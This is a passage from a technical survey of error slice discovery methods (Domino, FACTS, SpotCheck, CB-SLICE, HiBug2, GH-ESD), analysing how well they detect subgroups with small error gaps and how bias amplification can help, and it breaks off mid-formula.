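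The two rewards can be compared per member of the slice. If a mistake adds about 2 more units of loss than a correct answer, a 5-point gap in error rate raises the average loss by 0.1, and a 35-point gap raises it by 0.7. With λ = 1, which Yu and colleagues used on the dcbench benchmark, one extra link for every ten members adds as much to the score as the 5-point gap. The number of links per member can vary by far more than 0.7. In the blond hair example, the average rose from 2.9 at λ = 0 to 8.1 at λ = 2. So once λ is large enough to produce a coherent group, a weak slice's extra loss has little influence on which group the search picks, and a slightly denser group with an ordinary error rate can easily score higher.

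Lowering λ would give the loss more say, but it would also favour scattered mistakes over a coherent slice that contains mostly correct answers.

Another obstacle is the limit on slice size, which Yu and colleagues set at 5% of the validation data for sets of fewer than 5,000 examples and 1% for larger ones. They prove that the best solution always uses the whole allowance. In their celebrity photographs, the limit is about 150 of the 3,056 blond people and 170 of the 16,811 others. A slice that covers a fifth of the larger group would have more than 3,000 members, enough to confirm a gap between error rates of 15% and 10%, but the method would return only a twentieth of them.

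In the case studies, Yu and colleagues chose λ by running the search on half of the validation data and applying their 15-point accuracy threshold to the candidate slice on the other half. Users could lower the threshold to 3 points so that weak slices would pass. But for blond people, the second half would contain only about 76 members of the candidate slice. Their measured accuracy would typically be off by about 5 points, so many candidates would pass or fail by chance.

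## Experiments with slices of known strength

The calculations above predict that clustering methods will miss slices with small error gaps. Researchers can test this by planting slices, because they can then choose how strong each failure is. But few experiments have varied the strength, and those that did usually changed other things at the same time.

### Scores in the Domino benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues used five values of α, so their 1,235 settings could in principle show how discovery changes with slice strength. However, they report no scores in the text for individual values of α. They state only that low α makes discovery particularly difficult, without saying how large the effect is or which kinds of slice it applies to.

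The lower scores on rare slices are easier to interpret. They appeared with both trained networks and simulated models, and with every type of embedding. A smaller error gap can't explain them, because the simulated models have the same gap for all three kinds of slice within each type of data. The cause is probably the rarity of the slices. Lowering α makes a rare slice even rarer, so the remark about low α could be true of rare slices even if the size of the gap had no effect.

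In correlation slices, a low α should help a method that is scored on simulated models. With balanced variables, the slice covers 40% of the data at α = 0.2 but only 10% at α = 0.8, while the simulated error rates for natural images stay at 60% inside the slice and 25% outside. Slice members therefore make up 62% of all errors at α = 0.2 and only 21% at α = 0.8, so a method that returned random mistakes would score about three times as high on the weaker correlation. If correlation slices are harder to find at low α, the evidence must come mainly from the trained networks, where the gap between error rates inside and outside the slice probably shrinks as α falls.

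Eyuboglu and colleagues also found that methods often scored higher on simulated models than on trained ones. They suggest that the trained networks probably had smaller gaps, which would fit the prediction. But they also point out that the trained networks had failures that nobody had planted, and a method gets no credit for finding those. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### Three correlation strengths in NICO++

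In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from NICO++, a collection of photographs of animals, plants and vehicles in different surroundings. They sorted the photographs into six classes and paired each class with one of six contexts. Most photographs with grass, for example, show birds. Each class also appears in the five other contexts, which gives 30 bias-conflicting slices, such as birds on water. The benchmark has three versions of increasing bias strength, NICO++ 75, 90 and 95, named after the intended percentage of each context's photographs that show the paired class.

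When the team trained an ordinary network on each version, a higher correlation widened the accuracy gap between photographs that fit the pattern and those that broke it. A higher setting in NICO++ therefore means a stronger failure, which makes it more useful for this question than the mixed α values in Domino's benchmark.

The table gives precision-at-10 for six methods. Failure Directions trains an extra classifier for each class to predict which examples the network will get wrong. FACTS makes a network more biased before searching for slices, and ViG-FACTS is a later variant of it. LADDER and GH-ESD use language models to suggest possible failures. The figures for the last three methods come from the *GH-ESD* paper, including its own run of LADDER on NICO++.

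| Method | NICO++ 75 | NICO++ 90 | NICO++ 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure Directions | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| LADDER | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| FACTS | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GH-ESD | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Most methods score slightly lower at 75 than at 95. Each score averages 30 slices with ten photographs each, so chance alone would typically move it by 0.02 to 0.03, and probably more. Only LADDER's drop from 0.52 to 0.32 is clearly larger than that.

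It would be a mistake to conclude that strength hardly matters, because even the lowest setting is a strong correlation. If all classes and contexts were equally common, a share β of birds among the grass photographs would correspond to a correlation of

(6β − 1) / 5

between "shows a bird" and "shows grass". The three settings then come to 0.70, 0.88 and 0.94 on the scale that Eyuboglu and colleagues used for α, which stopped at 0.8. To match their lowest value, 0.2, only a third of the grass photographs would show birds.

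The pattern in NICO++ 75, the lowest setting, also seems to be stronger than the name suggests. In the training data for NICO++ 90, 7,494 photographs fit the pattern and 715 break it. Yenamandra and colleagues used every available photograph that fits, apart from those in the test set, so the other versions should also contain about 7,494. NICO++ 75 has 9,349 training photographs, so about 1,855 of them should break the pattern, which is 20% instead of 25%.

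The versions with larger gaps also have fewer examples per bias-conflicting slice. By the same count, these slices average about 62 training photographs in NICO++ 75, 24 in NICO++ 90 and 12 in NICO++ 95. FACTS forms its groups on separate validation data, where the averages are about 15, 6 and 3. The effects of a larger gap and fewer examples may partly cancel, which could be one reason why the scores are so flat.

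Some of the scores had little room to change anyway. Failure Directions returns one list per class, and five slices have to share the top ten photographs in that list, so its average can't exceed 0.2. It scored 0.19 in all three versions. Domino found almost nothing even at high strength, so it couldn't do much worse at low strength. The test set contains 50 photographs of each class in each context, so a bias-conflicting slice makes up a sixth of its class. If a method drew five sets of ten photographs at random from the right class, the best set would score 0.31 on average. Domino scored below that in every version.

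Chance raises FACTS's score more, because FACTS fits 36 groups per class and the score uses the best match. The best of 36 random sets would average about 0.44, so FACTS beats chance by less than its scores of 0.56 to 0.62 suggest. Those scores also cover only the top ten photographs in each list. When Yenamandra and colleagues extended each list on NICO++ 95 to the size of the true slice, FACTS recovered an average of 34% of the slice and Domino 15%.

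GH-ESD's high scores are little evidence of how well it finds weak slices. Its instructions to the language model for NICO++ listed all six contexts, so they gave away the attributes that defined the slices. GH-ESD then ranks photographs by how well they match a description such as "a bird on water", and precision-at-10 depends on that ranking, not on how often the classifier was wrong. The score varied much more with the model used for matching than with the strength of the correlation. On NICO++ 95, it ranged from 0.51 with one model to 0.71 with another. *GH-ESD* also trained its NICO++ classifiers in a way that increases reliance on the context, so the gaps were probably larger than ordinary training would produce.

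The number of slices may matter more than any of this. In Waterbirds, which consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the correlation is also 95%, but there are only two bias-conflicting slices. Domino scored 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.27 on NICO++ 95. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so a cleaner comparison needs data that researchers fully control.

### SpotCheck: failures at full strength

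Plumb and colleagues built such data for SpotCheck, the benchmark on which they tested PlaneSpot and other methods. A program draws simple images of colored shapes, and a network is trained to detect whether a square is present. In each setting, the researchers choose one to three slices, each defined by five to seven features such as "orange striped square, with text, on a speckled background". They mislabel every training image in those slices, so the network learns to misclassify such images. Across 100 settings, the networks were right on about 99% of images outside the slices and almost none inside them, so the error gap was close to the maximum.

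Because the program controls every feature, the researchers could check that the networks had no other failing subgroups and could therefore count false discoveries, which is impossible with most real photographs. A candidate slice matches a planted slice if at least 80% of the candidate's images belong to it. A planted slice is discovered if its matching candidates together contain at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices discovered, and the false discovery rate is the share of candidates that match no planted slice. This test is harder than precision-at-10 because finding ten typical images is not enough.

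| Method | Discovery rate (synthetic images) | False discovery rate (synthetic images) | Discovery rate (real photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Barlow divides the images with a decision tree. The false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out settings in which a method discovered nothing and ignore candidates ranked below the last one the method needed.

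Even with a gap of nearly 100 points, Domino missed more than a third of the slices. Some failures came from the clustering step rather than the embeddings. Plumb and colleagues looked at the ten settings in which PlaneSpot had merged slices most severely. In eight of them, the planted slices were easy to tell apart by eye on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, but the clustering step had failed to separate them.

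When a network had more slices, all four methods discovered a smaller share of them, and false discoveries became more common. All except Spotlight also did worse on slices defined by more features. Most features take one of two equally likely values, so each extra feature roughly halves the number of images in the slice, and the decline is partly due to this smaller size. Every method also had more trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

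A method's settings can affect which slices it finds. In a tuning experiment, Spotlight's discovery rate was 88% whether its minimum size was 1% or 2% of the data, but the two settings differed markedly in how well they found slices with five, six and seven features. A user who doesn't know how large the slices are has no good way to choose between the settings.

For the last column of the table, the researchers used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They mislabelled groups of photographs, such as those showing zebras or those showing elephants with people, and lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. They kept only the 65 settings, out of 90, in which the network's recall was at least 20 percentage points lower on every planted slice. Discovery rates were far lower than on synthetic images, despite the lower thresholds. Smaller recall gaps may have contributed, but real photographs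 are also more varied, and networks trained on them have failures that nobody planted. In follow-up experiments on COCO that varied one factor at a time, discovery again became harder with more slices and with more specific ones.

### When a weaker cause produces no failure

Plumb and colleagues also tested weaker ways of causing failures in 50 synthetic settings. When they mislabelled every training image in a slice, the networks learned all the intended failures in all 50 settings. When they flipped each label with a probability of 50%, the networks did so in 36 settings, and at 30% in only 5. Leaving the slice out of the training data never produced the intended failures, because the networks handled the unseen images about as well as the rest.

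A likely explanation is that at 30% noise, most labels in the slice are still correct, so a network that learns the most common label will be correct too. Label noise is therefore a poor way to produce a small gap on purpose, because a moderate amount may have no effect and a larger amount may cause a severe failure.

This result also casts doubt on some of Domino's noisy-label slices, whose highest stated noise level was 30%. SpotCheck's test labels are all correct, but if Domino's test labels contain the same noise as its training labels, a network that always gives the right answer would still show a measured gap of 30 points at 30% noise. Some of the 327 noisy-label settings may therefore contain bad labels but no network failure. However, photographs are harder to classify than colored shapes, and noisy labels may mislead networks more easily on photographs.

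### Simulated weaknesses in language models

A researcher who simulates a model's answers can set the error rate directly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *EvalTree* to compare methods that describe a language model's weaknesses in words. They used MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and WildChat10K, a set of 10,000 requests people sent to a chatbot. For each set, they wrote ten weaknesses, some broad and some narrow, and had a language model decide which questions each weakness covered. They then drew a random result for every question, with lower results more likely on the covered ones.

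They scored each method by comparing the questions covered by its reported weaknesses with those covered by the planted ones. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of questions covered by the reported weaknesses that belong to a planted one) with recall (the share of questions in planted weaknesses that the reported ones cover). It reaches 1 only if the two sets of questions are identical. Each method could report between 1 and 20 weaknesses.

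EvalTree, which arranges questions in a tree of skills, did best. For most report lengths, its F1 was higher than the highest F1 that QualEval or TextDiff reached at any length. QualEval sorts the questions into 20 skills and reports those with the worst results. TextDiff shows a language model 50 questions that the tested model failed and 50 that it passed, and asks it what sets the failures apart.

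TextDiff could hardly detect a small gap in failure rates. Suppose a weakness covers 10% of the questions, and the tested model fails 35% of those and 30% of the rest. On average, about six of the 50 failed questions and five of the 50 passed ones would involve the weakness, and neither a person nor a machine could recognize a pattern from that difference.

The design is more useful here than the ranking of methods. For each benchmark, Zeng and colleagues made three sets of simulated results that differed only in their probabilities. The questions and the planted weaknesses stayed the same, so a slice's size and coherence could not change with its strength. In NICO++, size does change with strength.

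Three sets are too few, however, to show where discovery starts to fail, and the dataset is too small to test very small gaps. A weakness that covers 5% of the 4,000 MATH problems searched has 200 problems. If the model fails 30% of the others, even a test of that exact group could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. The simulation also favors the methods, because the researchers use the same language-model procedure to decide which questions a weakness covers when they plant it and when they score the reports. The procedure's mistakes therefore count as correct.

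### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows how large the error gap must be for a discovery method to find a slice. To find out, a researcher could keep the data, the embeddings and the slice fixed, and change only the error rate inside the slice. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 images are in the slice, and a simulated classifier gets 10% of the images outside it wrong. The researcher would simulate predictions with error rates of 12%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40% inside the slice, for gaps from 2 to 30 points, and run each method many times at each gap.

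The experiment would also need a trial with a gap of zero. An embedding may place outdoor photographs close together whether or not the classifier has trouble with them, and a method that returned this group would get a perfect precision-at-10 even if there were no failure to find. Only an improvement over the zero-gap score would show that the method had used the errors. The researcher should also record how high the method ranks the slice, because a user may look at only the first few candidates.

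An ordinary test on the known slice would be a natural baseline for discovery methods. With 1,000 examples, it would detect a 2-point gap about half the time, a 3-point gap about 80% of the time and a 5-point gap almost always. If a discovery method needed a 20-point gap to reach the same 80% detection rate, the additional 17 points would be due to not knowing the subgroup in advance.

Simulated predictions would work for Domino, which needs only labels, predictions and an embedding from a separate model, but not for PlaneSpot or FACTS, which use the internal layers of a trained network. To test those two methods, researchers would have to train many networks, measure each one's gap on a large test set, and sort the results by gap instead of by α. They could start with networks that earlier benchmarks threw away, such as those from the 25 COCO settings that Plumb and colleagues excluded because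 at least one planted slice had a gap below 20 points.

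## Amplifying a model's bias before searching

Researchers can try to enlarge the failure before they search for it. Suppose the hospital trains a second model on the same X-rays but makes it rely much more heavily on chest drains. The original model misses 8% of collapsed lungs without drains and 5% of those with them. The second model might miss 60% and 5%, respectively. By the earlier calculation for clustering, each right or wrong answer from the second model would provide about 1.1 nats of evidence about the patient's group, compared with 0.008 nats from the original. An algorithm could then use the second model's mistakes to find the patients without drains, and the hospital could test the original model on such patients.

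FACTS, the method by Yenamandra and colleagues, works this way. The name stands for "First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice".

### How FACTS works

FACTS first trains a network with heavy weight decay, which is a penalty on the size of the network's internal weights. Training minimizes

average cross-entropy loss + λ‖W‖

where cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, W stands for the weights, and λ sets the strength of the decay. A strong penalty makes complicated patterns costly to fit, so the network settles for simple ones. If grass is easier to recognize than a bird, the network will tend to answer "bird" whenever there is grass. It sees every class equally often during training, because otherwise it might just give the most common answer every time.

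Nobody knows the attribute in advance, so the researchers need an indirect way to choose λ. They try five values between 0.001 and 2, and for each one they keep the version of the network with the highest training accuracy. They then compute the variance, within each class, of the probabilities that the network gives to the images' correct labels, and choose the λ with the highest average variance. A network that relies on grass gives "bird" a probability near 1 for birds on grass and near 0 for birds on water, so the variance is high. The variance could also be high because the network gives many birds a low probability for some other reason, but on NICO++ 95 this rule picked the λ that was best at exposing bias-conflicting photographs.

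In the second stage, FACTS takes the validation images of one class at a time and fits a mixture of 36 clusters. The likelihood of an image is similar to Domino's:

L = Σⱼ P(j) × P(z | j) × P(b | j)^γ

where z is its CLIP embedding and γ is again a weight. In place of the class that an ordinary network predicted, b is the list of raw scores that the amplified network gives to all the classes. FACTS assigns each image to the cluster that fits it best and lists the clusters from lowest accuracy to highest. To name a cluster, a captioning program describes its images, and the most frequent keyword becomes the label, as in "birds: water".

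### What each step contributes

Yenamandra and colleagues tested the parts of FACTS on NICO++ 95 by replacing them one at a time. To test the first stage, they sorted the training photographs of each class by the probability of the correct label, lowest first, and measured average precision, which is 1 if all the bias-conflicting photographs come first. A random order would score about 0.05 here.

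| How the network was trained | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.14 |
| A loss that favours easy examples | 0.13 |
| Squared loss with an extra variable for each example | 0.22 |
| Only the last layer trained | 0.25 |
| Heavy weight decay (FACTS) | 0.31 |

Heavy weight decay more than doubled the score, to 0.31, although at that level many ordinary photographs are still mixed in with the conflicting ones. The score also depends on when training stops. When the team chose the point where accuracy differed most between classes, the score fell to 0.06, about the same as for a random order.

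The accuracy gap on the training photographs was 0.23 for the amplified network and 0.001 for the ordinary one. This difference mainly shows that heavy weight decay prevents memorization. An ordinary network can memorize its training images, including the exceptions, and then makes almost no errors on them, which is why, according to Yu and colleagues, slice discovery needs separate validation data. The ordinary network did have a gap on new photographs, so the two figures don't show that heavy weight decay can enlarge a gap that is small on new data.

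The second-stage experiments are better evidence for amplification because they did not score the clusters on memorized photographs. Precision-at-10 was 0.38 with CLIP embeddings alone, and adding the predicted label did not change it. Adding the amplified network's full outputs raised it to 0.62, whereas using an ordinary network's full outputs instead gave only 0.36.

Part of this advantage may come from the way NICO++ is built. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out that a plant on rocks gets a high score for "mammal", the class paired with rocks, so the six class scores together nearly reveal the context. Their simpler method, which uses only the probability of the correct class, scored 0.42 at the 95% setting, against 0.59 for FACTS. When they reran the FACTS code, their scores (0.53 to 0.59) were slightly lower than the published ones.

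A model that only answers "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" has no other classes whose scores could reveal the context. Its output could show that an X-ray breaks some pattern, but the CLIP embedding would have to show whether the pattern involved drains, monitor cables or something else.

### Deliberately biased models in training

Researchers were already training biased models to make a second model fairer. The biased model's mistakes point to examples that break the correlation, and researchers give those examples more weight when training the second model.

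*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains both models at once. The biased model's loss multiplies each example's influence by p^q, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the correct label and q sets the strength of the effect, so examples that are already easy count more. In one test on coloured handwritten digits, 99.5% of the training images had the colour assigned to their digit. On test images without this correlation, accuracy was 35% with ordinary training and 63% with this method.

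*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) stops training the first model early, before it can memorize the exceptions, then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats the examples the first one misclassified many times. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of its mistakes. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. A set this impure can be good enough for training, but a person looking through it for a slice would see mostly other images. The method also needed some group labels for tuning, and without them accuracy on the worst group was 62.5%.

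In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, Li, Liu and Hu (2023) give every training example its own adjustable variable, which they add to the network's output. These variables help fit the hard examples, so the network itself learns less from them. The method reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds without using any group labels.

*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains the biased model on generated images that share the bias, then treats the real training images it misclassifies as bias-conflicting. This avoids the memorization problem because the biased model is never trained on the real images.

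All these methods start from a failure large enough to be worth correcting. Using a restricted model to find a weak slice requires more assumptions. The slices it finds are also failures of the original model if the original uses an attribute slightly, the restricted model uses it heavily, and the same inputs are exceptions to the pattern for both.

### Will the restricted model use the attribute?

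A small gap doesn't prove that the original model uses the attribute. Collapsed lungs without drains might be smaller on average and harder to see, so the model would miss more of them even if it ignored drains. An amplified model might still identify the right patients, because drains are correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. But the hospital would be wrong about the cause, and making the model ignore drains would not help those patients.

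Restricting a model increases its use of an attribute only if the attribute is easier to learn than the real signal. In Nam and colleagues' experiments with the coloured digits, the correlation between digit and colour cut accuracy on balanced test images from 96% to 50% when the task was to recognize the digit, but made almost no difference when the task was to recognize the colour. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that models exaggerated a bias in their training data mainly when group membership was easier to recognize than the class.

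Restricting a model can have the opposite effect when the attribute is faint. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment on digit images with an added pixel that hinted at the label. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, favours simple patterns. This preference hurt performance when the pixel was bright but helped when it was faint, because the digit was then the more dominant feature. A restricted model may also fail to learn a complicated attribute. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that limiting the training data can keep a model from learning complex, unreliable cues. For example, if a model does slightly worse on X-rays from one brand of scanner because of subtle differences in image texture, a restricted model might never learn to use the texture.

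The effect of weight decay also varies. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved that in a type of linear model, raising the weight penalty somewhat above the value that gives the best ordinary test performance makes the model rely more on the misleading feature. This supports the approach of FACTS. But *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that in networks trained with masks over parts of the image, weight decay was one of the most important settings for robustness to misleading features.

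Weak slices can arise in two ways, and amplification probably suits only one of them. In the first, drains and collapsed lungs are strongly correlated in the training data, but the original model has mostly learned to recognize the lung itself. A restricted model may well rely on the drain instead. In the second, the correlation is weak, so the drain is of little use to any model. Yenamandra and colleagues largely exclude this second case, because they count an attribute as spurious only if one label dominates among the examples that have it, typically accounting for at least 70% of them.

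Liu and colleagues' results on MultiNLI give some evidence about small gaps. The task in this dataset is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral), and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. The table compares how over-represented several groups are among the ordinary model's test errors and among the restricted model's training errors. The ordinary model's figures are calculated from its accuracy on each group and its overall accuracy of 82.4%.

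| Group | Ordinary model's accuracy | Over-representation in its errors | Over-representation in the restricted model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with negation | 67.9% | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Contradiction, no negation | 77.0% | 1.3 times | 1.35 times |
| Entailment (it follows), with negation | 80.4% | 1.1 times | 1.14 times |
| Contradiction, with negation | 94.5% | 0.3 times | 0.19 times |

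The restricted model somewhat widened the largest accuracy gaps, but it barely changed the gap for the group whose accuracy was only 2 points below average. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point to improve the second model, not to make the first as biased as possible, so a stronger restriction might widen the gaps more. Still, these results are no reason to expect a restricted model to always magnify a small gap.

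### Do both models fail on the same inputs?

Two biased models can rely on different parts of the same bias. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) trained several models to exploit a correlation with gender, changing only the random initialization. One relied mainly on the lips and another on the hair, so they could disagree about which faces broke the pattern. Lee and colleagues therefore train several models briefly, use their votes to choose which examples to discard, and train the final biased model on the rest. Discarding examples that break the pattern helps because they had made the model less biased even when they were only 1% of the training data.

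A newer study, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), found more stability. It uses two auxiliary models to rank images by how likely an audited model is to fail on them because of a shortcut. When one auxiliary model at a time was retrained and the audited model stayed fixed, the top 20% of images still contained roughly the same share of the audited model's errors. However, one auxiliary model is for a sensitive attribute and the other has reduced bias, so the result doesn't show that heavily restricted models would be equally stable.

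The amplified model is partly meant to disagree with the original. Yenamandra and colleagues show photographs that the original model classified correctly and the amplified one got wrong. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each answer show that the original relied on the animal or object and the amplified model on the background. Amplification could therefore group the members of a weak slice even though the original model gets most of them right. But it could also produce a coherent group on which the original model does no worse than elsewhere.

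### Returning to the original model

Every candidate therefore needs a test on the original model. A FACTS cluster's low accuracy is not enough to confirm an error slice, especially if it was measured on the amplified network. But ranking clusters by the original model's accuracy would make weak slices hard to find again, since a cluster with 92% accuracy hardly stands out from others at 95%.

To test a candidate attribute, the hospital would label fresh X-rays for it and compare the original model's error rates on X-rays with and without it. The comparison would include all the fresh X-rays, not only those the amplified model got wrong. Both models will tend to misread blurry images, so the original would probably make extra mistakes on the X-rays the amplified model got wrong, even if it ignored drains. Labels inferred by an algorithm are a poor substitute for checking by hand. In *Reproducibility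 study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), group labels from SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps of a model's decisions, were sometimes only 20% accurate for minority groups.

Amplification can reduce the number of candidates, though it doesn't reduce the data needed to confirm a single small gap. By the earlier formula, confirming one of ten candidates takes about 1.7 times as much data as a single test, compared with 3.1 times for one of a thousand. A hospital could also search the training X-rays, because the amplified model has not memorized them, and keep all its held-out X-rays for the test.

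For language models, researchers can estimate the original failure rate from the amplified one. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model to expose rare behaviour. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) apply this idea to failures that additional training has made rare, such as code that compares passwords insecurely. They push the model's word probabilities back towards those of the version before that training, and then beyond them, until the failure is common. Using about 1,000 labelled answers, they measure the amplified model's failure rate and how quickly it changes with amplification, then extrapolate back to the unamplified model.

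Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. That precision is useful for a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers, which could take hundreds of thousands of answers to measure directly. The hospital would need more precision, because it has to distinguish a miss rate of 8% from one of 5%, a factor of only 1.6. The method also requires someone to specify the failure first, and it works less well when the failure takes several forms, because amplification does not always reproduce them all.

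### Where FACTS can be used

FACTS needs the original training data, or data with the same correlations, so an outside auditor with only the model and some test images may be unable to use it. It also looks only for correlation slices. If a model fails on hay because it has seen too few pictures of hay, or on street signs because their labels are wrong, there may be no shortcut to amplify.

Yenamandra and colleagues also assume that each example has at most one misleading attribute. Many X-rays show both a chest drain and monitor cables. If cables are the easier cue, the amplified model may rely on them and leave the patients without drains as hard to find as before.

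## Defining subgroups more precisely

Amplification is meant to widen the error gap. Detection can also be improved without widening the gap, either by finding candidates that contain fewer examples from outside the slice or by testing fewer candidates. Suppose a slice has a 15% error rate, against 10% elsewhere. Confirming it takes about 4,200 examples if half the candidate comes from outside the slice and 1,000 candidates are tested. It takes about 400 if the candidate contains only examples from the slice and is the only one tested. Purity and the number of candidates each account for roughly half of that reduction.

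### Better embeddings

In a clustering method, purity depends mainly on the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested several embeddings while keeping Domino's mixture model fixed. On simulated models for natural images, CLIP gave a precision-at-10 of 0.57. That was 9 points above BiT, a network trained on images alone, and 23 points above a network with random weights. On trained models, CLIP and BiT tied, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points.

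Embeddings trained on medical images or signals together with their written reports also did well on simulated models. An embedding for chest X-rays scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. An embedding for EEG recordings of brain activity scored 0.697, compared with 0.532 for the activations of a seizure classifier.

On correlation slices, the classifier's own activations did almost as well as CLIP. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a classifier that relies on drains will probably represent them internally. If it barely uses drains, it may barely represent them, which is the problem GEORGE has with weak slices. An outside embedding represents an X-ray the same way whatever the classifier's error rate. That is a good reason to prefer an outside embedding for weak slices, but it is only an inference, since the benchmark was meant to exclude small gaps.

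The scores on correlation slices are also hard to attribute to any embedding. On natural images, a baseline that only sorted examples into the four cells of the confusion matrix beat Domino's mixture model on these slices.

### Grouping errors by named concepts

CB-SLICE (Konforti and colleagues) replaces the embedding with named attributes. It requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a list of yes/no concepts, such as "black bill" or "forest background", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. If the label is wrong, the model made an error either in predicting the concepts or in predicting the label from them.

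The method first finds the concepts that matter most to the mistakes. For each misclassified example, it measures how far the predicted label probabilities ŷ would move if concept i were fixed at "no" or "yes":

Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) D(ŷ with i = 0 ‖ ŷ) + cᵢ D(ŷ with i = 1 ‖ ŷ)

where cᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class and clusters the mistakes by the model's scores for them. To name a cluster, it looks for the concepts whose change would most alter which cluster an example belongs to.

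The resulting clusters were much purer than those of other methods. On Waterbirds, with one version of the model, 76% of the members of the matched clusters belonged to the true slice, compared with 24% for Domino. Part of this improvement comes from discarding the correctly classified images, as Konforti and colleagues suggest. Their accuracy figures imply that the model misclassified about 38 landbirds, 30 of them on water, and 57 waterbirds, 16 of them on land. Splitting the mistakes by true class, without using concepts, would therefore give an average purity of about 53%.

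The clusters contain no correct answers, so their more useful output for a weak slice is its name, such as "no drain", which the hospital can test on all its X-rays.

### Searching combinations of tags

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) defines attributes before forming groups. A GPT model proposes attributes, such as background clutter, and possible tags for each, then assigns tags to every image. A slice is any combination of tags. The search adds one tag at a time. Adding a tag can never enlarge a group, so once a group has fewer than ten images, the search drops it and all its subdivisions. For combinations of four attributes, this search ran about 510 times faster than checking every combination separately.

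The groups are easy to name, but there are many of them. On photographs of five kinds of bear, Chen and colleagues found 1,086 three-tag error slices for a single network. They count a slice only if performance is at least 20 points below the overall figure, which excludes weak slices by definition, but a group can still fall that low by chance. If a network is right 78% of the time, as theirs was in a later test, about 5% of ten-image groups will do so even though the network is no less accurate on that kind of image. With a 3-point threshold, about 38% would.

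A user looking for weak slices should probably start with single tags. *GH-ESD* ran HiBug2 on object detectors, and HiBug2 returned 183 single tags, 713 pairs and 2,770 triples. Correcting for 183 tests instead of 3,666 would require about a quarter less data. Single-tag groups are also larger.

### A comparison that happened to include small gaps

Most of the gaps in the CB-SLICE experiments were large. In one exception, Konforti and colleagues trained an ordinary network to classify people in CelebA photographs as male or female. Blond men were one of the two slices they wanted methods to find. The network was only about 3 points less accurate on blond men than on other men, while two concept bottleneck models had much wider gaps on the same data.

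| Model | Accuracy on blond men | Accuracy on other men | Gap (points) | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.6% | 98.9% | 3.3 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | not applicable |
| Bottleneck, trained in two stages | 76.9% | 96.6% | 19.7 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Bottleneck, trained in one stage | 69.8% | 97.0% | 27.2 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

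The last four columns give precision-at-10, averaged over both slices. For this comparison, HiBug2 used CelebA's own attribute labels and kept any combination with below-average accuracy. The small gap was probably real, because the ordinary network misclassified about 8 of 182 blond men, compared with the 2 expected from the error rate for other men.

Domino's score hardly changed with the gap, and the scores of GEORGE and HiBug2 were highest where the gap was smallest. These results don't show that weak slices are no harder to find. Domino's 0.61 is an average, so its score for blond men alone could have been as low as 0.22. The paper also describes the other slice inconsistently, as women with heavy make-up in one place and apparently as women without lipstick in another. Finally, hair colour is easy to see, so a method could group blond men together without using the errors at all, which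 would fit the flat scores well.

### Hypotheses and graded membership

*GH-ESD* starts from sentences instead of tags. It focuses mainly on object detection, where a failure often depends on how things relate to each other, as in "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model lists conditions that might cause failures, based on a short description of the task. A second model captions a sample of image regions, and the language model turns recurring details in the captions into further hypotheses.

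The image-reading model then answers, for each object, whether the hypothesis fits. The method turns its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" into a membership score between 0 and 1:

c = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

To test a hypothesis, the method takes the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by score and slides a window along the list. In each window with at least five objects, it fits a straight line of error against score. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2.

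A trend can use data better than a cutoff because a cutoff treats a doubtful member (c = 0.55) like a near-certain one (c = 0.95). If c really is the probability of belonging to the slice, the expected error rate at score c is

p + c(q − p)

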